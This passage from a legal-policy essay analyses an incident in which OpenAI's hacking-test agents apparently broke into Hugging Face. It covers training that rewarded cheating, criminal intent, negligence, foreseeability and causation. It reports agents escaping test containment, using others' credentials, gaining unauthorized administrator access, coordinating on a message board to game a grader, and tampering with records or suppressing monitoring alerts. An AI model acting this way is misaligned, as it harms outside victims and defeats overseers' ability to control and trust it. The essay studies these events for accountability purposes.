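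| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 700 agents attacked another company, mainly to learn about a grader | Unintended means | Some agents put the group ahead of their own tasks |
| OpenAI's research systems, 19 July 2026 | Agents gained administrator access to a computing cluster | Unclear | What they wanted the access for |
| More than 80 losses of control, alleged | Agents escaped OpenAI's control during testing | Cannot be sorted | Few details are public |

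The figure of 80 in the last row comes from the California Attorney General, who alleges that OpenAI admitted to it but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The complaint also mentions unauthorized access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. No court has tested these claims yet. Without details, the figure is a poor measure of harm, because it could cover both break-ins at hospitals and brief escapes that affected nobody outside OpenAI.

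The problem is not confined to one developer. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards.

### What training rewarded

Whether any of these agents had an unintended goal depends on what they learned in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely, so the model learns to cheat if cheating earns a high score.

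OpenAI used AI monitors to search the records of millions of training and test attempts, and found agents acting without authorization. In one attempt, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and received a high reward. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed off-limits infrastructure more and more often. Unauthorized communication between agents was about as common throughout, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

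These trends come from a single run, with no comparison to a model that was never rewarded for cheating. Part of the rise could reflect growing skill, since a model has to be fairly capable to find such flaws. The individual cases still show that OpenAI's training process rewarded conduct that OpenAI did not want.

It is harder to say whether the model acquired bad habits or a new goal. It may have learned a habit of using any available method on whatever task it receives, or it may have learned to pursue high scores for their own sake. OpenAI wanted the tasks solved, so the second would be an unintended goal. Both would lead an agent to try to fool a grader, so the breach does not show which one the model learned. Researchers might be able to find out by convincing agents that nobody would grade their work. An agent that cared only about scores would then have no reason to cheat, while one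 with bad habits might cheat anyway. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs, which would also help settle the question.

The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's usual instructions is some evidence against the model pursuing a fixed goal everywhere. The model could still have a fixed goal and act on it only when restraints are weak.

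Autonomy also contributed. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to find and use the message board. Of the tasks that agents discussed there, 93 per cent came from the 198 that no model had solved. Agents that could have stopped and reported an impossible task kept working and eventually turned to riskier methods. This supports the worry that longer unsupervised work gives misaligned agents more chances to do damage, at least when they have no acceptable way to give up.

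The breach is therefore strong evidence that misaligned agents can harm outsiders, but only weak evidence that goals acquired in training have caused such harm. The best candidate for such a goal is some agents' willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and even that was aimed at passing OpenAI's test.

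## Laws that require intent or knowledge

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* concludes that federal hacking law would probably prohibit what OpenAI's agents did if a human had done it. But most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act. Prosecutors can't charge the agents, because they are not legal persons. OpenAI is a legal person, but there is no public evidence that any employee wanted the intrusion. Statutes that require a guilty mind are therefore much harder to apply here than negligence law, which largely avoids this difficulty.

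The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on, ranks four mental states. The table applies them to an imaginary manager who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July.

| Mental state | What it requires | What it would mean for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result is the person's aim | Wanted the agents to break into another company |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | Was practically certain that they would |
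| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Realized that they might, and went ahead without a good enough reason |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Did not realize that they might, but should have |

### "Intentionally" in the federal statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. A related offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and as a result "recklessly causes damage" (govinfo). *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that this offence might apply to OpenAI, which switched off safeguards on a powerful hacking model and left it a route to the internet.

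That may well describe recklessness, but in this offence recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. A manager who took a foolish risk that agents would escape did not intentionally access Hugging Face's servers.

Schneier asked how the breach differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. He said he had not meant to cause damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the statute required intent only for the unauthorized access, not for the damage, and he had written the program to get into computers he had no right to use. OpenAI's instructions, by contrast, ruled out such methods. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 case in which a court let a claim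 proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage. But Porsche, like Morris, meant to reach the machines it damaged.

The statute also lets victims sue, but only for losses that result from a violation, so they too must prove intent. It expressly rules out claims over negligently designed software. No court has yet decided how to find intent when an AI program causes an intrusion, as The Indian Express reported, and the recent appeal in *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned agents acting for human users. In June 2026, President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI, but Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) points out that the order did not widen the offence.

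### "Knowingly" in California

California Penal Code section 502 applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. This wording suits agents better because nobody has to have wanted the intrusion, and a person can cause access through a machine. The Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that make the conduct an offence, so a defendant need not know that the conduct is illegal but must know those facts.

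According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), OpenAI's position is that it did not instruct or foresee the agents' conduct and did not know about it beforehand. A lawsuit filed in September alleges that OpenAI acted knowingly. The public evidence falls between these two accounts. The employees who noticed the forbidden internet access in May and the message board in June knew that agents were breaking the rules of OpenAI's own tests, which is different from knowing that agents were entering another company's servers.

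Some American courts have added together what different employees knew and attributed the total to the company. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses this approach as a model for AI cases. It would help at OpenAI, where the leaders who handled the July crash had not heard about the message board. But the total wouldn't include an intrusion that no employee knew about. The case against the company would be much stronger if internal documents showed that someone knew agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens in May and let similar tests continue.

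Since January 2026, another California law has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents acted alone, but it could still say that it did not know, because this law does not remove the need to prove intent or knowledge where another law requires it.

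### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed, because the company or individual "would have to be at least reckless". In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he explains that they would have to be "substantially certain the crime would occur" and go ahead anyway. That is closer to the Model Penal Code's definition of knowledge than to its definition of recklessness, so his standard may be higher than "reckless" suggests.

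Gervais and Nay think recklessness is a promising basis for punishment because it focuses on the decision to deploy a system. In their experiment, agents met repeated failures and kept finding new ways to pursue their goal. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, deployers can less plausibly deny that they knew the risk. By this standard, the July restart looks fairly bad given the earlier escapes, although the managers may have honestly believed they had fixed the problem.

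Cohen and colleagues advise companies to write down their risk assessments before they reduce safeguards, because a documented analysis can be a defence. The same document could also help the prosecution. If a memo lists escape onto the internet as a risk, it proves that its readers knew of that risk, which is one of the two things recklessness requires.

Proof of recklessness about the access would not be enough under either statute, since one requires intent and the other requires knowledge. Wilful blindness can sometimes substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, a test that recklessness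 does not meet.

Under this test, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI thought the agents were probably breaking into other companies and took steps to avoid finding out. OpenAI did leave off monitors that it used elsewhere, but no public evidence shows that it did so to stay ignorant. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could infer guilt when a company declines to stress-test an opaque system in a high-risk setting. That seems to go further than *Global-Tech* allows, because a company may skip a test to save time. The Model Penal Code is more favourable to their view because it does not require deliberate avoidance. It treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact is untrue.

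### Innocent agents and the programmer's knowledge

An adult who sends a small child to steal a bicycle is guilty of theft, even though the child is not. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent, and the same reasoning covers a person who tells an AI agent to hack a rival. The doctrine attributes the child's act to the adult, but the adult must already have the guilty mind, so it doesn't apply if the adult sends the child for a newspaper and the child steals a bicycle instead.

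In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a case where a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by hiring people online to do small jobs that together amount to a crime. If the workers don't know what the jobs are for, everyone involved may lack criminal intent.

When the law requires knowledge that a program lacks, courts have also looked at what its programmer knew. In April 2017, a fault cut off the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine from outside market prices. A trading program owned by Quoine customer B2C2 then sold ether for about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades. When B2C2 sued for breach of contract, Quoine argued that B2C2 had known the buyers were making a mistake. But programs had made the trades on both sides, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

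In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether in case market data ran out. The court found that he had not done this to exploit a mistaken buyer, and B2C2 won.

This approach works for a fixed program because somebody wrote the rule that produced the trade, and a court can ask what that person had in mind. *'Hard AI Crime'* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) makes a similar point about Navinder Sarao, whom it blames for setting off the 2010 "flash crash". His trading software placed orders he intended to cancel, and because it followed his strategy, investigators could trace the manipulation back to his choices. A trading system that learns for itself might discover the same trick even if its owner told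 it only to make money.

The Singapore judges stressed that B2C2's program always gave the same output for the same input. A trained model can be equally repeatable. The main difficulty is that nobody wrote a rule telling OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so a court would have no particular thought of a programmer's to examine. It could ask what OpenAI's researchers knew, and they knew they had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. But section 502 requires knowledge of access, not just of a tendency. Mukherjee and Chang propose treating an agent's observable pursuit of a goal as evidence of what the people behind it intended. Here the agents were mostly trying to pass OpenAI's test by forbidden methods, which suggests that training rewarded passing tests, not that anybody wanted a break-in.

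### Judging agents by objective standards

One of the Singapore judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing such prices, whatever the programmer had in mind. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI programs in general. It argues that these programs have no intentions, so a law that depends on intention may let people escape liability by using AI. It proposes that courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a statute requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

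Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. In American law, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A chatbot that invents a criminal record for a senator can't know or disregard anything in this sense, so Ayres and Balkin would treat it like a badly designed product. They argue that the law considers a speaker's actual state of mind to protect human liberty, which a program doesn't have. If people feared punishment for honest mistakes, they might say too little.

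However, any defendant who goes to prison will be human. Carelessness may be a good reason to make OpenAI pay Hugging Face, but it is a much weaker reason to convict an engineer of hacking. Such a conviction could also discourage useful work like OpenAI's test, which was run to find out how dangerous its models were. Ayres and Balkin's proposal is much more persuasive in the areas where they apply it, defamation and copyright, because those disputes are usually about money.

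Gervais and Nay instead object to the premise that AI systems have no intentions. They think it overlooks how often the law ascribes intent based on outward behaviour, as when it holds people to contracts they claim to have signed as a joke. Their practical disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is fairly small, because Ayres and Balkin would also have courts ascribe intentions to programs, and both pairs want human beings or companies to be held responsible for the result.

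### Crimes without a culpable person

Nerantzi and Sartor accept that an AI agent can intend things in a limited sense. A trading agent that places false orders to raise its profits has chosen a means to an end, which criminal law can recognize as a form of intent. But they too think the agent cannot deserve punishment, because it does not respond to moral reasons. They call a crime like this a "hard AI crime" if the agent acted autonomously, humans took no part in its decisions, and nobody behind the agent intended the crime or could reasonably have foreseen it.

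The Hugging Face breach meets the conditions for a hard AI crime that concern the agents, because they chose the intrusion without human direction. But it may not meet the condition that concerns humans, because OpenAI had two months of warnings. If someone was reckless or criminally negligent in light of those warnings, the breach was not a hard AI crime, even though the statutes may not cover that person.

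In genuine cases, Nerantzi and Sartor would leave criminal law unchanged and deter the agent itself. They draw on the economist Gary Becker, who assumed that offenders weigh the expected gain from a crime against the expected penalty. Suppose a trading agent could make $100,000 by manipulating a market and has a one in four chance of being detected. Because 0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000, a penalty above $400,000, entered as a cost in the agent's calculations, would make the expected penalty larger than the gain. A machine built to maximize a number is not subject to the objections critics raise about people, that they are not this rational and that threatening them purely for deterrence is degrading.

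However, the proposal assumes that the designer can write the penalty into the agent's goals and that the agent will respond as intended. This is least likely to be true of misaligned agents. OpenAI's agents had no explicit table of gains and losses that an engineer could edit, and many of them ignored a plain prohibition. A penalty that depends on detection also gives an agent a reason to hide. If the trading agent learned to cut the chance of detection to one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already shown an interest in tampering with their own records.

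Someone also has to build the deterrent into the agent. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project suggests punishing only people who fail to include such a compliance mechanism in their agents or who delegate to them carelessly, so punishment would again depend on human conduct.

### Punishment and compensation

The gap in this case is mainly in punishment. On the public evidence, neither statute clearly allows a conviction for the intrusion. A manager who consciously took an unreasonable risk could fairly be blamed but could still fall outside both statutes, because recklessness about the access satisfies neither. Legislators could largely close this gap by making it a crime to run a dangerous agent recklessly. Mishcon de Reya raises that possibility for Britain, whose computer misuse law dates from 1990. Gervais and Nay compare such offences to existing laws against endangering people,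 which apply even when no harm follows, though they worry that broad offences would discourage innovation.

Krook would go further and create some offences that require no guilty mind. These would make convictions easier, but they could punish people who had taken every reasonable precaution, and it is far from clear that such people deserve punishment. An offence of recklessness would spare them.

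The gap in compensation is narrower. Victims can sue under both hacking statutes, but they have to prove the same mental states as a prosecutor. Hugging Face could instead sue for negligence, which requires neither intent nor knowledge. That claim would depend largely on whether OpenAI should have expected its agents to do something like this. The experts in The Straits Times think a civil case has better prospects than a criminal one. Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, so the intent requirement will not be the only reason if it goes uncompensated.

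## Whether developers' own warnings make the harm foreseeable

A negligence claim over the Hugging Face breach would be easier to win if the AI industry had described the danger beforehand, and it had done so in general terms for years. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But such warnings may be too vague to win a case. Foreseeability helps decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether it took reasonable care, and which of the resulting harms it must pay for. A warning can be specific enough to settle one of these questions but not another.

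### Duty, care and the kind of harm

People owe a duty of care only to those whom their carelessness could be expected to endanger. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards pushed a man onto a departing train, and he dropped a package of fireworks. The explosion toppled scales further along the platform, and they injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could have expected the push to endanger her.

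California's courts treat foreseeability as one of several factors in deciding whether a duty exists, and they ask whether the general kind of carelessness involved tends to cause the general kind of harm that occurred. A company that runs hacking agents with a route to the internet plainly endangers other people's computers, so even a fairly general warning would help to establish a duty. Courts are more hesitant to find a duty when the loss is purely financial, as much of Hugging Face's may be.

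To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a court asks how likely the harm looked beforehand, how bad it could have been and what it would have cost to prevent. Answering these questions takes more detailed evidence than a general warning that AI is dangerous. A company cannot work out from such a warning alone whether to buy a better firewall or pay someone to read its agents' working notes.

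A careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen. In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. Molten metal from welding set floating cotton waste alight, which ignited the oil and burned a wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's charterers could not have been expected to know that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that they did not have to pay for the fire damage, even though they could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf.

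The exact course of events usually matters much less than the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went exploring, a lamp fell in, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a child burning himself on a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. American courts apply a broadly similar test.

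The result can depend on how broadly a court describes the harm. The Hugging Face breach looks foreseeable if the court describes it as an intrusion into another company's computers, but bizarre if the court describes it as 700 agents organizing themselves on a message board to study a grader. *Hughes* favours the broader description, but courts don't always choose it. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten salt. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid reacted chemically and the vat erupted a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal refused to treat the eruption as a kind of splash, and the injured man lost.

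If a court uses the broader description, it may not need to know why the agents attacked. Hugging Face suffered the same kind of harm whether the agents were trying to pass a test or pursuing an unintended goal acquired in training. So although misalignment makes an agent's exact conduct harder to predict, the resulting harm may still be legally foreseeable.

### From general warnings to specific ones

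The most general warnings are executives' statements about catastrophe. Several nonprofit groups collected them for a lawsuit against five developers in November 2026. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they quote Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". They also cite Elon Musk of SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and a paper by Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

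Altman's statement would help to show that OpenAI's leadership thought advanced AI could endanger outsiders, which supports the claim that the company owed them a duty. It proves very little about the breach, because human extinction is a different kind of harm from the copying of four private code repositories, and predicting extinction is not evidence about test environments or stolen passwords. Statements by Amodei or Musk are weaker evidence against OpenAI, because they show only what the company could have heard from its competitors.

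Safety frameworks are policies in which a developer lists dangers and the safeguards it will apply when its models reach certain abilities. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes thresholds that cover misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, weapons production and automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that listed eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. These included "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control, and a model that keeps running inside the company without permission.

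These documents would show that a leading developer was planning for loss of control five months before the breach, so OpenAI could hardly call the idea far-fetched. But most of the named scenarios involve sabotage or escape, and none specifically covers agents that steal from a third party to pass a test. OpenAI's own policies would be better evidence. California alleges that the company failed to follow them, and courts generally accept this as evidence of carelessness. Such a failure isn't proof, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires. Anthropic, for instance, describes its main safety policy as best practice that sometimes goes beyond regulation.

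System cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's abilities and misbehaviour, come much closer to the facts. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for an early version of its o1 model described a hacking exercise in which the target program had failed to start. The model searched the test network, found a misconfigured control interface and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag. OpenAI wrote that when the assigned goal proved impossible, the model had gathered more resources and reached the goal in an unexpected way. Nearly two years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also looking for flags, and many of their tasks were impossible.

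The o1 episode would be strong evidence that OpenAI should have expected an agent with an impossible hacking task to look for a way around it, and should have checked what the agent could reach. The episode does not show how often agents would attack strangers, because o1 did not harm anyone outside OpenAI.

Another warning from before the breach concerned the limits of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's admission that its model's most concerning behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review, during monitored use inside the company. Anthropic had found it hard to reproduce long runs on a network in that time. A careful developer could have inferred that it needed to monitor its agents while they worked, but OpenAI let some agents run for days without the monitors it used elsewhere.

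The warning that best matches the breach came too late to prove that OpenAI should have foreseen it. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The company warned investors that agents working for hours or days could break into other systems "before effective intervention is possible", according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned that the consequences of misaligned behaviour could become more severe as models gain autonomy.

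Anthropic also described past incidents in which four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that one model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that these models had pursued goals beyond their tasks.

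The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July could not have warned OpenAI either, although the earliest dated from April, before the Hugging Face breach. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* explains that a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company running the tests, knew this until additional monitoring revealed it. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they may simply have been mistaken about what they were attacking.

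The prospectus will matter much more in a future victim's lawsuit, especially if Anthropic is the defendant. Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubted that prosecutors could convict OpenAI, expects civil cases to be harder for later defendants. He told The Straits Times that proving a similar incident was foreseeable "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

OpenAI's own records from May and June are better evidence for Hugging Face than anything a developer published. They concern the same tests, the same package service and, in one case, agents that used other people's Hugging Face tokens. The leaders who restarted the tests may not have known all of this, but that is a weaker excuse under negligence law than under the hacking statutes, because negligence would depend on what a reasonable company would have told them.

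### How the plaintiffs use the warnings

California argues that OpenAI's warnings show the company knew its models behaved unpredictably, which made the attack foreseeable and its promises of strict controls and constant oversight misleading. The state also cites material from after the breach, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These reports can't show what OpenAI should have known in July, but they are relevant to California's request for a court order, which depends on what might happen next.

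Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Executives' predictions of catastrophe suit this purpose fairly well, because the groups are asking the court to prevent a future harm rather than to award damages for a past one. The predictions would be much less useful to Hugging Face. Florida's separate suit over harm to ChatGPT's users relies on allegations that OpenAI ignored warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A warning addressed to the defendant is usually better evidence than a remark in an interview, because it leaves less doubt about who knew what.

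Neither California's suit nor the nonprofits' is a negligence claim, so the courts may never decide whether OpenAI was negligent towards Hugging Face. But California's public nuisance claim involves a comparison similar to the one in negligence. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

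OpenAI has publicly replied that the state singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). That complaint may be reasonable, but it would be an awkward defence to negligence, because if every major developer had identified the problem before July, a reasonable developer would have known about it. OpenAI could answer that its statement describes what the industry knew in November, after learning from the breach.

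### Comparing the risk with the cost of a safeguard

Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this kind of comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee who should have been aboard was away. Hand reasoned that it is careless to omit a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

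B < P × L

If a precaution reduces the probability of harm without eliminating it, P is the size of the reduction. Suppose a safeguard for a year of hacking tests costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a harmful escape from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a reduction of 1.5 percentage points. If an escape would cause a loss of $50 million, the safeguard saves 0.015 × $50 million = $0.75 million on average, and omitting it is reasonable. If the loss would be $500 million, it saves $7.5 million, and omitting it is careless. Omitting the safeguard becomes careless once the loss exceeds about $133 million ($2 million divided by 0.015).

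Warnings affect which figures a court will accept. A report that agents often escape supports a higher P, while evidence that they can reach hospitals or banks supports a higher L. The table also uses invented figures, and in every case the safeguard costs $2 million and removes three quarters of the risk.

| What the developer knew before the tests | Chance of escape without the safeguard | Chance with it | Loss | Average saving | Omitting the safeguard |
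|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives had said that AI is dangerous | 0.2% | 0.05% | $50 million | $0.075 million | Reasonable |
| System cards had described agents breaking rules in tests | 2% | 0.5% | $50 million | $0.75 million | Reasonable |
| The same, and the agents could reach hospitals | 2% | 0.5% | $500 million | $7.5 million | Careless |
| The developer's own agents had recently escaped | 10% | 2.5% | $50 million | $3.75 million | Careless |

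Developers will find it particularly hard to dispute their own risk estimates. If a company estimated the risk at 2 per cent in an internal memo, its lawyers will struggle to persuade a jury that 0.2 per cent was realistic.

Courts rarely do this calculation because nobody has reliable figures, and judges usually ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done. But under the formula, Hugging Face's stronger complaint seems to be that OpenAI did not use monitors that read the agents' reasoning. Switching off the hacking classifiers at least served the purpose of the test, whereas these monitors would not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI already had them, so the extra burden was probably modest. If the company's estimate of how early its current monitors would have raised the alarm is roughly right, the benefit could have been large.

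Even a small risk can be enough for liability when preventing the harm costs little. The owners of two ships damaged in the *Wagon Mound* fire brought a separate case with different evidence, and the courts found that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known there was a slight chance of the oil catching fire. In 1966, the Privy Council held the charterers liable because the risk was real and stopping the leak would have cost them nothing. The two cases had opposite results largely because of what the evidence showed about the engineer's knowledge, and a developer's warnings could likewise affect the outcome of a case by showing what the developer knew.

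Warnings of catastrophe do not fit the formula well. CBS News quotes Anthropic's statement that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would support a very high figure for L. But if the loss were $500 trillion, a safeguard that reduced its probability by one in a million would be worth $500 million, and developers would be careless to omit almost any safeguard. A court would probably want evidence that the particular safeguard reduces the probability of catastrophe, and nobody can currently measure that.

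### Warnings that prove too little

A developer could reasonably object that Altman's remarks don't prove carelessness, because if general warnings were enough, every harm an AI system caused would be foreseeable and the foreseeability requirement would exclude nothing. But general warnings can make a company's response to later signs of trouble look worse. An ordinary software company might reasonably treat the crash of an internal package service as a nuisance. A company that has spent years warning about AI-powered cyberattacks, and is running hacking agents at the time, has much more reason to find out what caused the crash.

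Another objection is that causing foreseeable harm is not always careless. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and injured a woman in the road. The club knew this could happen, because balls had left the ground about six times in thirty years. The House of Lords still held that the club had not been careless, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small. Car makers also know that some of their customers will crash. If foresight alone created liability, negligence would become strict liability for anyone who thought carefully about risk.

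Testing also has social value, because a developer that never tested its models' hacking skills might release a far more dangerous model by mistake. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that developers test a model before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of".

These points justify running hacking tests, but not with weak containment. If a developer does not know what a model can do, it should build a test environment that would hold a more capable model than it expects. Anthropic said that such environments increasingly need the same security as its other systems. The cricket club has a better record than OpenAI, which resumed its tests after two months of warning signs.

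### Whether liability rewards silence

If plaintiffs can use a developer's warnings against it, its lawyers may advise it to publish less. This is a serious worry because other developers and the public rely on these disclosures. Much of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face breach, for example, comes from OpenAI's own report and from an investigation it allowed at its offices.

However, silence protects a developer less than it seems to. The test for negligence is what a reasonable developer should have known, so a company that publishes nothing can still lose if its rivals' system cards described the danger. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents during a lawsuit, and jurors may think worse of a company that knew about a danger and hid it. If the company acted on a written risk assessment, that document can help it defend against a negligence claim, as it can against a charge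 of recklessness.

The law also requires some disclosure. American companies must describe their risks before they sell shares to the public, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out important facts, so Anthropic would have taken a considerable legal risk by omitting its models' intrusions. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

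Compulsory disclosure does not guarantee candour. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Securities law also encourages companies to list every conceivable risk, and such a list may be too vague to help a victim. The specific account of the four intrusions is stronger evidence than most of the other 93 pages of risk factors. Companies that stay private do not have to publish a prospectus.

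American evidence law addresses a related worry, that a company might put off repairs because they would look like an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, and California courts have a similar rule. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, after the breach, OpenAI said it was introducing stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for intervening when models misbehave. Hugging Face could not use these changes to prove that the July tests were negligent, but it could use them for other purposes, such as showing that better isolation was feasible if OpenAI denied it.

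The rule applies only to improvements made after an accident, not to everything the company says about the accident, so it would not necessarily keep out OpenAI's description of the breach as a "warning shot". It also would not help OpenAI much if agents escaped again, because the improvements would have come before the new accident. A later victim could use them to show that OpenAI knew about the danger and had a way to reduce it.

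The objection about silence is strongest for testing. A developer that never looks for misbehaviour has no embarrassing records, and a victim who says it should have looked must show what a reasonable test would have found. That is difficult without access to the AI model, and may be impossible if no test could have detected the flaw. US aviation law offers a partial template. It bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, although claimants can use the factual findings of the Board's investigators. If legislators required developers to run certain tests and gave the developers' incident reports similar protection, victims would still have the facts, but they would have to prove for themselves that the developer was at fault.

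## Whether an agent's act breaks the chain of causation

Even a developer that foresaw trouble can argue that its agent caused the harm, not the developer. A claimant has to prove both factual and legal cause. Factual cause depends on whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Legal cause depends on whether the defendant should still be liable, given what happened between the carelessness and the harm. If a later event ends the first wrongdoer's liability, American lawyers call it a superseding cause, and English lawyers say that it breaks the chain of causation.

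### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Courts usually decide factual cause by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the carelessness, so the result depends heavily on which careless act the claimant chooses. If the careless act was resuming the hacking tests on 7 July, causation is easy to show, because without the tests OpenAI's agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week. If it was leaving off the monitors that read agents' reasoning, Hugging Face would have to show that the monitors would have raised an alert and that staff would have acted on it. OpenAI's own estimate helps show that there would have been an alert. Whether staff would have acted is less certain, because they let the test continue after an alert reached them on 27 June.

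Causation is also hard to prove because well-made agents cause harm too. Suppose a carefully trained agent would leak a client's files in 4 of every 1,000 jobs, and a carelessly trained one leaks them in 10. Carelessness then accounts for (10 − 4) ÷ 10, or 60 per cent, of the leaks. Civil courts require only that carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, so every victim could win. If the careful agent's rate were 7 in 1,000, carelessness would account for 30 per cent of the leaks and every victim could lose, including those whose files leaked because of it. On figures like these, carelessness must more than double the risk for victims to win.

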